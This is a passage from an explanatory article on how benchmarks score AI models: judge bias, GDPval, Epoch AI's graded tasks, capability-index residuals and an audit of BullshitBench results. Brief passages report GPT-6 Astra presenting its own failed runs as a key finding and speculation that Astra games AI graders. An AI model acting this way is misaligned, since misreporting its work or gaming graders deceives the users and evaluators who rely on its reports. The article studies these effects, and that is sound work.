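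Judges with similar agreement rates can also rank models differently. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three judges compare the original EuroLLM-9B with a version that had received medical training.

| Judge | Agreement with clinicians | Agreement, ties left out | Trained version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.4% | 86.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.5% | 84.8% | 34.2% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 71.4% | 85.7% | 70.7% |

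Qwen rated the model clearly worse after training, Muse rated it clearly better, and Gemma rated it no differently. The agreement rates did not predict this split. One reason may be that only three of the 1,325 pairs contained an answer from any of the newly trained models, and the trained EuroLLM-9B typically wrote almost four times as many words as the original. A judge that does well on familiar response styles may do badly on a new one. Preference leakage is also possible because Muse uses the same chat format as the model that wrote the training answers, although Muse gave the trained Gemma-3-27B a lower win rate than the other two judges did.

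Although GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger than the five open models tested, it agreed with the clinicians less often than any of them, on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs.

### GDPval and its automated judge

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, many of which call for files such as spreadsheets or slide decks. On 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models with work by a human professional. They judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the human's, the highest share of any model tested.

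The experts gave different reasons for favouring each model. Claude stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost to the human mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude lost most often because it hadn't fully followed the instructions. Claude led on every type of file, but GPT-5 led on plain text. An employer who needs a slide deck for a client may be right to prefer Claude's, but Claude's lead is weak evidence that it was better at the underlying work. The models also had different tools, since the researchers ran Claude through its own app so it could use a new feature for creating files.

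Patwardhan and colleagues also roughly measured how much such polish raises a model's win rate. Without changing the model, they gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work, view each page as an image and avoid excess words. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Some of the gain may come from better content, because the prompt also asked for correctness.

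Expert comparisons are slow, so the researchers built an automated judge based on GPT-5. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. The judge's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. A judge that declared every pair a tie would get at least 50%, so the gap is larger than it looks. Measured from 50%, the judge achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement (15.7 points out of 20.8).

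The judge agreed with experts less often on capable OpenAI models, and its agreement fell further below the experts' agreement with each other for these models than for other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, which is plausible for a judge based on GPT-5. But agreement would also drop if the judge were too harsh on OpenAI's models. The average difference between the judge's and the experts' scores for each model would show whether the judge was favouring OpenAI's models or marking them down.

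Later users of GDPval have relied more heavily on model judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compares models' work with the experts'. As a check, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Pairs of judges agreed 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. This shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on one judge, but all three could share a preference that experts lack.

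*WorkFactory* (2026) uses a model-judged version of GDPval and instructs the judge not to infer a model's identity from its style. This may prevent deliberate favouritism, but it probably can't stop a judge from favouring a familiar style, since the judges in the preference leakage experiments favoured their student models' answers without being able to recognise them.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

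Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had people grade models on tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. A model's score was the share of rubric items it met, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.

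Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

A 17-point lead is large, but with a small number of tasks it could be due to chance. If there were again 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the margin of error would be about 17 points either way, and the lead would be barely distinguishable from chance.

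If Fable's lead is real, one explanation is that Epoch's tasks need abilities that most benchmarks don't test. Another is that Astra is better at satisfying automated graders than human ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the second view in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writing that Astra seems very good at aiming for what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is his impression, not a measurement. Epoch could test this by having a model judge apply the same rubric to the same work. If Fable's lead were smaller than under human grading, the judge's errors would favour Astra.

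Two examples from the first round show what experts can notice. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that saw only the finished report could easily give credit for the finding. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Fable's chart might have scored higher under a rubric that adds points for each piece of information.

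Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This may reflect a general preference for AI-written reports over human ones rather than self-preference in the strict sense. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether each model also prefers other models' work to the human's.

### Experts' preferences and mistakes

GDPval's results show that experts respond to presentation too. Blind comparison also doesn't fully hide which model produced a response. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down because of its reputation.

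Expert marking is also noisy. When other professionals reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they favoured GPT-5's work in 23% of ratings. The clinicians in AutoMOOVE often disagreed about why an answer was better even when they agreed on the winner. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.51 on which answer was more clinically sound and 0.31 on which was safer.

One person's standard can also drift. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes marking eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven of them in one evening. A script he had written to check his consistency showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level. If someone marked all of model X's answers before Y's, such a drift would give Y an undeserved lead, which shuffling the answers prevents.

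Using more experts reduces the noise but is expensive. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 in wages. At that rate, evaluating one model would cost about $170,000, although later comparisons on the same task are probably quicker.

Adding more experts doesn't cancel out a preference they share, such as a liking for bold headings. Taste in layout may vary a lot between readers, since the two people in Soumik's markdown check agreed on barely half the pairs. But professionals in one field may share conventions that general readers don't. A benchmark team can test for a shared preference by giving its experts the same answer in two formats, as researchers do with model judges. If the experts consistently prefer one format, the team has to decide whether that preference belongs in the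 score before it uses their marks to correct a model judge.

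## Comparing a lead with results on other benchmarks

Benchmark teams can also check a lead against the model's results on other benchmarks, without marking any answers again. If the lead reflects general capability, the model should also do well on other tests, especially those that need no judge. Multiple-choice exams and programming problems with automatic checks, for example, give no credit for a friendly tone. If a model leads only when a judge reads its answers, the lead probably comes from something other than general capability.

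No model wins every test, so one defeat elsewhere proves little. A more careful check uses the residual:

residual = actual score − score predicted from the model's results on other tests.

### Predicting a score

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the prediction needs a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, which it links through the models that have taken several of them. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

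expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities from benchmark scores alone and fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

A benchmark's slope determines how large a lead to expect. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Moving from 145 to 150 on the index raises the expected score by 10 points on WeirdML but by 24 on ARC-AGI. A 20-point lead that is ordinary on ARC-AGI may therefore be unusually large on WeirdML.

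Suppose two models have been tested on a judged benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Capability on other tests | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | 62% | 80% | +18 |
| Y | 152 | 67% | 66% | −1 |

X leads by 14 points, although its other results predict that it would trail by 5, which leaves 19 points to explain. The capability estimates must exclude the benchmark in question, because including X's 80% would have raised its predicted score and made the residual smaller.

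Chance alone can produce a residual of this size. Epoch's model allows for noise, with a standard deviation of

2σ × √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. Epoch's starting assumption for a typical benchmark is a σ of about 10 points, which gives X a standard deviation of 9.7 points. A residual of +18 or more then has a probability of about 3%. But on a leaderboard with 20 such models, the probability that at least one has so large a residual is more than 40%, and that model is quite likely to be in first place.

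Subtracting the predicted score from the actual one removes most of the effect of general capability. The residual still combines specialised ability, stylistic fit, favouritism by the judge, contamination and chance, so it can show that a lead is unusual but not why. The prediction may also be too high, because developers can train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. A model trained this way could gain a good deal from its style on a judged test and still have a residual near zero.

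### How closely benchmarks agree

The residual test works only if results on one benchmark predict results on another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. At that correlation, if scores are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random will come out in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time. Closely matched models will switch order more often than randomly picked ones, so it is not unusual for the leader on one benchmark to come second or third on another.

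The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (In its notes on the analysis, Epoch swaps these two figures and mentions 15 benchmarks, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs had as few as five models in common.

Part of this agreement only reflects the difference between old and new models. One of Epoch's benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and nearly any test would put those two in the same order. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single dimension explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, but 77% after he removed the trend over time.

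Krakauer also suggests that general capability has begun to explain less of the variation in benchmark scores. On four benchmarks, a single dimension explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. The second figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence. If the trend is real, large residuals will become more common even with fair scoring.

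*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) gives a better idea of how accurate predictions can be for current models. It uses the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis in July 2026. The average of a model's other results explained 77% of the variation in scores on four tests of professional and agentic work, which leaves a typical error of almost half a standard deviation. If models' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the prediction will typically be wrong by about 7 points for one model and 10 for the gap between two. The residual test can therefore detect an unexpected lead of 20 points, but not one of 3.

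### General capability and "Claudiness"

Residuals are more informative if they form a pattern across many tests. Principal component analysis (PCA) can reveal such patterns. It calculates the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If scores in mathematics and coding usually rise together, the first component will be close to their average. The second will then be the difference between them, which separates models that are better at coding from those better at mathematics.

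In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variation in the scores behind the index. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 for the 12 most important benchmarks, so it looks like general capability. The second component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data of the same shape. These were its largest weights:

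| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by agents | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

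A colleague of the article's author looked at the weights for this component and said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

"Claudiness" is a profile of abilities rather than a response style. Claude models were good at agentic tasks and weaker at vision and difficult mathematics. Most of these tests check a result, such as a completed task or a final answer, so headings and a pleasant tone can't account for much of the pattern. Suppose Claude scored 10 points higher on a judged test of agentic work than its general capability predicted. Stylistic fit would be a poor first guess, because Claude also did better than expected on agentic tests that check results.

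The component also depends on estimated scores. Few models had been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar results. If a Claude model had no score for video and those five were other Claude models, it received a score close to theirs. This could make a model family look more uniform than it is and strengthen a component that was already borderline.

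Zhu avoided this problem by using only configurations with all 12 scores, and the standard check against random data supported just one factor. This doesn't refute Epoch's finding, because his data could hardly have revealed a weakness in vision. He had left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had been tested on it.

Newer results support part of the pattern. To calculate a *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability from the tests in one subject. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Comparing the two scores is a residual test for a whole subject, although it somewhat understates the gap because the general ECI includes the same mathematics tests.

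Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better in software engineering than their general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a Math ECI within one point of their general ECI.

A similar calculation could help detect stylistic fit if it produced two indexes, one using only judged tests and the other only automatically scored tests, with the same mix of subjects in both. If a model scored 160 on the first and 150 on the second, the judging probably raised its first score. Epoch's present data isn't ideal for this because the index leaves out benchmarks that report Elo ratings, many of which depend on votes or judges.

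Epoch also asks why one dimension explains so much. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated skills because customers want them all. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that explanation is right, a large residual is less suspicious than it looks, because any developer can produce one by concentrating on one skill.

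### Latent factors and scaling laws

PCA treats all variation in scores as meaningful, including a benchmark's own quirks. Psychologists usually prefer a latent-factor model, which explains each score by a few unobserved abilities and an error specific to the test:

score = loading₁ × ability₁ + loading₂ × ability₂ + … + error.

The loadings measure how much the test depends on each ability. AI researchers more often use scaling laws, which predict scores from the size of a model or the computation used to train it. Kearns compared the two approaches on 4,395 open models and 19 reasoning tasks.

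Using a basic latent-factor model, Kearns found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. This factor was partly a proxy for model size, which explained 47% of its variation. Larger models did better on almost every task, but much of the correlation between tasks remained after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

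All 19 tasks were multiple choice, and the program took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Length, tone and layout could not affect the result, yet a dominant factor still appeared. This is good evidence that the general factor in benchmark scores does not come only from benchmarks rewarding the same style.

Kearns then combined the approaches in a model where size influences several abilities, which in turn influence scores. To test it, he left out one task at a time and predicted the results of the best-scoring models on that task. The average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the combined model. Size alone predicted poorly, but the difference between the other two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

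The main reason to use latent factors to look for stylistic fit is that they come with an error term for each benchmark. If one benchmark's rubric rewards bullet points, the effect goes into that benchmark's error and shows up as a residual. But if half the benchmarks in the analysis use judges that favour bullet points, this preference becomes its own factor or part of the general factor. It then raises the predicted scores of models that use bullet points, and the residual test doesn't detect it. The prediction should therefore use benchmarks that need no judge.

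### Judged preference and measured knowledge

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared judges' scores with measured results. They first looked at eight leading models on four leaderboards. Chatbot Arena uses human votes and Arena-Hard uses a model judge, while HELM and LiveBench mostly score answers against a key.

| Leaderboards compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
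| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Leaderboards with similar scoring methods agreed most closely, as one would expect if the scoring method affects the ranking. But with only eight models, the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9. Feuer and colleagues write that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

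Their training experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, with about 152,000 questions, all with known answers. They then gave three versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, a round of preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to write more like the preferred one.

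| Model | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models won more often on Arena-Hard but scored slightly lower on knowledge. Magpie's win rate more than doubled while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, with a margin of error of half a point on each score, so its Arena-Hard result was not a sign of greater knowledge. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Magpie also became considerably safer, so its training changed more than its style, and its explanations may have become clearer too.

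Feuer and colleagues also investigated what drives judges' verdicts. They asked four judges for an overall preference and for separate ones on five criteria, then compared the scores across models. The correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. The high correlation for style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that has already chosen a winner may also rate the winner's style higher, particularly since "style" is the vaguest of the five criteria.

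The researchers got stronger evidence by editing the best model's answers. They changed one important fact in each answer, and separately had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the originals to be repetitive, sarcastic or as brief as possible while keeping the factual claims. The errors lowered the model's score by 13%, repetition by 8%, brevity by 63% and sarcasm by 96%. A model with a 40% win rate would drop to about 35% with a serious mistake in every answer, and to about 15% with the shortened answers.

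Making an answer sarcastic is a more drastic edit than introducing one wrong fact, because it affects the whole answer rather than one sentence. Compression may also have removed useful explanations. Even so, a judge that deducts so little for an important error is a poor measure of accuracy. The experiments used one judged benchmark, mostly small models, and judges from 2023 and 2024.

In a more recent example, from the software company Faros AI's *The effort halo*, a judge scored code changes that had failed every automatic test. The model with the highest average score, 0.86, had solved only 16% of all the tasks. Another model had solved 33%, but its failed changes received a lower average, even though they looked closer to working solutions when people read them.

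### When a test measures something new

Some benchmarks are meant to produce different results from the rest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks, and argues for tests of more distinct abilities. EBR-bench, which Mantell and Stewart describe, uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Such a test should produce large residuals if it works, but so should a biased judge, so the residuals can't show which of the two caused them. The same problem applies to BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge nonsensical questions.

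Zhu proposes two further checks for new benchmarks. The structural check removes the effect of release dates and tests whether the new benchmark belongs to a factor of its own. The predictive check uses the other benchmarks to forecast the new one's scores, and tests whether several factors do this better than a simple average.

The two checks gave different results for the four tests of professional and agentic work. These tests did not form a separate factor, but three factors predicted their scores slightly better than the average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. Three factors also did better than the average on the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement doesn't show that professional work needs a special ability. When Zhu used decision trees to make the predictions, the average did better. Neither check would rule out stylistic fit, because a judge's unusual taste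 can produce a separate factor just as a real ability can.

A better approach is to measure the same ability in two ways. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this kind of comparison in 1959. Suppose a new benchmark uses a judge to test whether models notice false assumptions. Its designers could add a test that a program can score, in which the model marks each question as sound or unsound. They would also need a judged test of something unrelated, such as travel advice. If the new benchmark correlates at 0.8 with the program-scored test and 0.4 with the travel test, it mainly measures the ability to notice false assumptions. If the correlations are reversed, it mainly measures what judges like.

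Even a test scored by a program may miss part of a model's ability to handle false assumptions, since a model can label a question unsound when asked but still answer it in conversation as if it were sound. Zhu points out that when no existing benchmark covers an ability, a new test needs evidence from outside the leaderboard. For false assumptions, researchers could have people use several models for real work and count how many mistaken beliefs each person still holds afterwards.

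## An audit of Claude's lead on BullshitBench

BullshitBench tests whether models object to questions that make no sense. One question asks about calibrating the "pyloric resonance frequency" of a busy database, although "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach. Peter Gostev of Arena, who created the benchmark, publishes the answers, verdicts and rubric, so outsiders can investigate why Claude models lead it.

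The second version has 100 questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The judges are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each gives an answer 2 for clear pushback, 1 for a partial challenge or 0 for accepting the nonsense, and the benchmark averages the three scores. In early 2026 Arena reported these results:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
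| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points on Claude's lead over Qwen and 11 points on its lead over GPT-5.4, so neither lead is likely to be due to luck.

By May 2026 the leaderboard had 156 rows, with a separate row for each reasoning setting. According to Gostev's project page (petergpt, *BullshitBench v2*), the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* puts Claude above 90%, well ahead of GPT and Gemini. Qwen has reportedly matched Claude at 95%. If so, Anthropic is not the only developer whose models push back this often, and the test can barely separate the leaders any more because they have only five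 questions left to improve on.

The blogger Ashita Orbis reanalysed 8,000 published answers, 100 from each of 80 model configurations. *Benchmarking “Bullshit Detection”* describes the investigation, and a longer companion piece, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, gives most of the figures. Orbis has published the scripts and discloses doing the work with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on the models at the top of this leaderboard. The data predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results concern Claude's lead in early 2026.

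### Objections that earn no credit

Under the rubric, a response scores 0 if it treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers the question. More generally, judges have to decide whether the user would still believe the premise after reading the response, and whether the answer outweighs the objection.

Gemini 2.0 Flash lost all its points this way on a question about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a board resolution. It pointed out that the phrase was not a standard legal term, but then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave it 0, the same score as an answer that didn't flag the term at all. Orbis concludes that the benchmark measures whether models push back, not whether they detect nonsense, and that the chart title "Detection Rate" is therefore misleading.

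To find out how often this happens, Orbis searched the failing answers for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept". The phrases appeared in 194 of 3,242, or 6%, though the critique gives 4.5% elsewhere for the same phrases. They appeared in 32.8% of passing answers, so they do seem to indicate real objections, but the search missed about two-thirds of the answers in which the judges saw clear pushback. If it missed the same share of objections in failing answers, the true figure would be about 18% (6/0.328).

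Human labels would give a better estimate. If two people read a random sample of 200 failing answers and marked whether each one flagged the nonsense, the margin of error would be at most about 5 points, assuming no more than 18% of all failing answers flagged it.

Orbis also tried a looser search that included words such as "metaphor" and "analogy", which raised the share to 25%. That count is much less reliable, because those words were more common in failing answers (19.3%) than in passing ones (10.3%). They can appear in answers that call a phrase only a metaphor, but also in answers that praise the metaphor and then calculate the result.

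### Giving half credit

Orbis then estimated how scores would change if each failing answer that flagged the nonsense received 1 instead of 0. The table gives the average score of each developer's models, out of 2.

| Developer | Published score | Half credit, explicit objections | Half credit, loosest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.352 | 1.364 | 1.382 |
| OpenAI | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.860 |
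| Google | 0.627 | 0.677 | 0.826 |
| DeepSeek | 0.428 | 0.483 | 0.668 |
| ByteDance | 0.402 | 0.437 | 0.582 |
| Baidu | 0.267 | 0.327 | 0.447 |

Giving half credit for explicit objections barely changes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which goes from 0.583 to 0.582. If the search found only a third of the objections, tripling the changes would still leave a lead of 0.580. Even the loosest count, which credits many answers that went along with the nonsense, leaves a lead of 0.522.

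These averages mix old and new models, so they don't show whether half credit could change which model comes first. GPT-5.4 pushed back clearly on 48 questions. Even if it got 2 points for each of those and 1 point for every other question, the most that half credit would allow, its average would be 1.48, well below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.87. Half credit for flagging nonsense therefore couldn't put GPT-5.4 ahead, however many objections the text search missed.

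GPT-5.4 could close the gap with Claude if answers that object and then help got full credit, but it would need full marks on at least 39 of the other 52 questions, even with half credit on the rest. Orbis's critique is therefore a good reason to rename the chart, but it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

The critique also calls the rewarded behaviour refusal, but its own figures don't support this well. Only 14.7% of Claude's passing answers contained what Orbis classed as a direct refusal, and the share was 0.9% among models with no known training on Claude's outputs. The search may have missed some refusals, but most models seem to have passed by explaining what was wrong with the question.

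### Short answers and long ones

Claude's answers averaged 1,488 characters, while the averages for the other groups in Orbis's comparison ranged from 3,777 to 4,448. Orbis argues that shorter answers help Claude, because the rest of a long answer can easily outweigh the objection it contains.

Some of the evidence fits that explanation. Among models with no known training on Claude's outputs, passing answers were only 56% as long as failing ones. But the extra length could also be a result of accepting the nonsense, rather than the reason for failing. An answer that dismisses "fiduciary intensity" as meaningless can be short, while one that accepts the term may include a definition, a formula and a table. Claude's passing and failing answers were equally long on average, so being brief wasn't enough to pass.

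Orbis also compared 25 pairs in which the same model answered with different amounts of reasoning. With more reasoning, Claude's answers became 47 characters shorter on average and scored 0.043 points higher, while other models' answers became 155 characters longer and scored 0.037 points lower. Across the pairs, the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Length would account for only about 14% of the variation in score changes. An extra 155 characters is also only about 4% of a typical answer from these models, so it is unlikely to obscure an objection that was clear before.

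Gemini 3 Pro is a more dramatic case. Asked about an invented legal concept, it scored 2 without reasoning, with an answer of 3,299 characters that began by rejecting the premise. With reasoning, it wrote 4,255 characters, called the question "magnificent", offered an analysis based on psychology, and scored 0. The passages quoted from the second answer offer to answer the question and contain no objection, so they don't support Orbis's view that this answer shows a better understanding of why the premise fails. The first answer was more than twice as long as Claude's average and still got full marks, so where the objection comes and how firm it is seem to matter more than length.

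Gostev (2026) has another explanation for the effect of reasoning. In his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, he described reading GPT-5.4's reasoning, which often contained one line questioning the premise, followed by some 20 paragraphs of attempts to solve the problem anyway. He suspects that developers have trained such models to solve a task no matter what, but says he isn't certain.

Researchers would need length-matched rewrites to measure the effect of length alone. They could shorten GPT-5.4's failing answers to about 1,500 characters, keeping every objection and the same balance between objection and advice. They could also lengthen Claude's passing answers to about 3,900 characters without adding any help with the nonsense. If the judges then raised GPT's scores or lowered Claude's by more than scores change when they re-mark an unchanged answer, length would be affecting the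 result.

A regression-based length adjustment would be a poor substitute, because accepting the premise itself leads a model to write more.

### The three judges

Orbis initially suspected that the Claude judge favoured Claude, so its critique compares each judge's average score for a developer's models with the average from the other two judges. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the other judges did, while the Claude judge scored Anthropic's models 0.045 points lower.

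Readers can use these differences to work out roughly what each judge gave, because a judge's difference from the average of all three is two-thirds of its difference from the average of the other two.

| Judge | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.322 | 0.717 | 0.605 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.397 | 0.943 | 0.454 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.337 | 0.647 | 0.690 |

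Anthropic leads by a wide margin under every judge, and by the most under Google's. Removing the Claude judge would reduce the lead only from 0.583 to 0.572, so Claude's self-preference explains almost none of it.

The GPT judge's 0.261 points are weaker evidence of self-preference than they look, because this judge gave an average of 0.953 points across all the answers, about 0.16 more than the other two judges. Subtracting that difference leaves an extra 0.10 for OpenAI's models, and even this may come from how the judges treat partial challenges. When the panel's average fell between 0 and 1, the GPT judge gave a 1 in 89.7% of cases and the Gemini judge in 0.8%. If OpenAI's models often challenge a premise and then answer anyway, as GPT-5.5 did on 39 questions, a judge lenient towards such answers will raise their scores even if it doesn't favour OpenAI.

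The three judges did not agree especially well, and at least one dissented on 30% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.664 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.796 when larger ones counted more. This disagreement could affect the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but not Claude's lead, which appears under all three judges.

All three judges could still share a bias that people don't have. Gostev says he read many of the answers and thinks the judges work, but he is one reader, and he designed the test. To find such a bias, people would have to score answers from every leading model without knowing which model wrote them.

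### Models trained on Claude's outputs

Orbis also suspected that models trained on Claude's outputs had picked up habits that the rubric rewards. Anthropic has disclosed that Moonshot used 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, MiniMax 13 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The reanalysis compares these developers' models with the rest.

| Group | Configurations | Average score | Average length (characters) |
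|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20 | 1.352 | 1,488 |
| Trained on Claude's outputs | 6 | 0.646 | 4,448 |
| No known training on Claude's outputs | 48 | 0.656 | 3,856 |

The second and third groups scored almost the same. The scores show no sign of preference leakage either, since the Claude judge rated the second group 0.022 points lower than the other two judges did on average.

This comparison is too weak to show that training on Claude's answers never helps. The second group has only six configurations, and the groups may differ in age and general capability. The exchanges may also have contained few false premises. If they were mostly about programming, for example, a student model would have had little chance to learn when to object. These models didn't learn to write short answers either, so their low scores don't show whether brevity raises Claude's score.

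Qwen 3.5 averaged 1.615 across two configurations, although Anthropic's disclosure did not name its developer. Orbis treats it as an outlier because its scores matched Claude's exactly on 64% of questions. The matches could come from training on Claude's outputs, but two models that both reject most of the questions will often agree however they were trained.

### The correlation of 0.965

For the same reason, the most striking number in the reanalysis doesn't show whether the benchmark simply rewards models for behaving like Claude. Orbis found a correlation of 0.965 between a configuration's benchmark score and the share of questions on which that configuration got the same score as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

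Suppose for simplicity that each answer either passes or fails, and that Claude passes 91% of the questions. If another model passes a share g, and its passes are unrelated to Claude's, the two will agree on a share

A = 0.91 × g + 0.09 × (1 − g) = 0.09 + 0.82g.

A model that passes 20% of the questions agrees with Claude on about 25%, one that passes 50% agrees on 50%, and one that passes 80% agrees on about 75%. Agreement rises linearly with the score, so the correlation would be close to 1 even though the models have nothing else in common. The correlation would be just as high with any other reference model that passes nearly everything. With Qwen 3.5 as the reference, Orbis got 0.976, and the critique itself concludes that the figure isn't specific to Claude.

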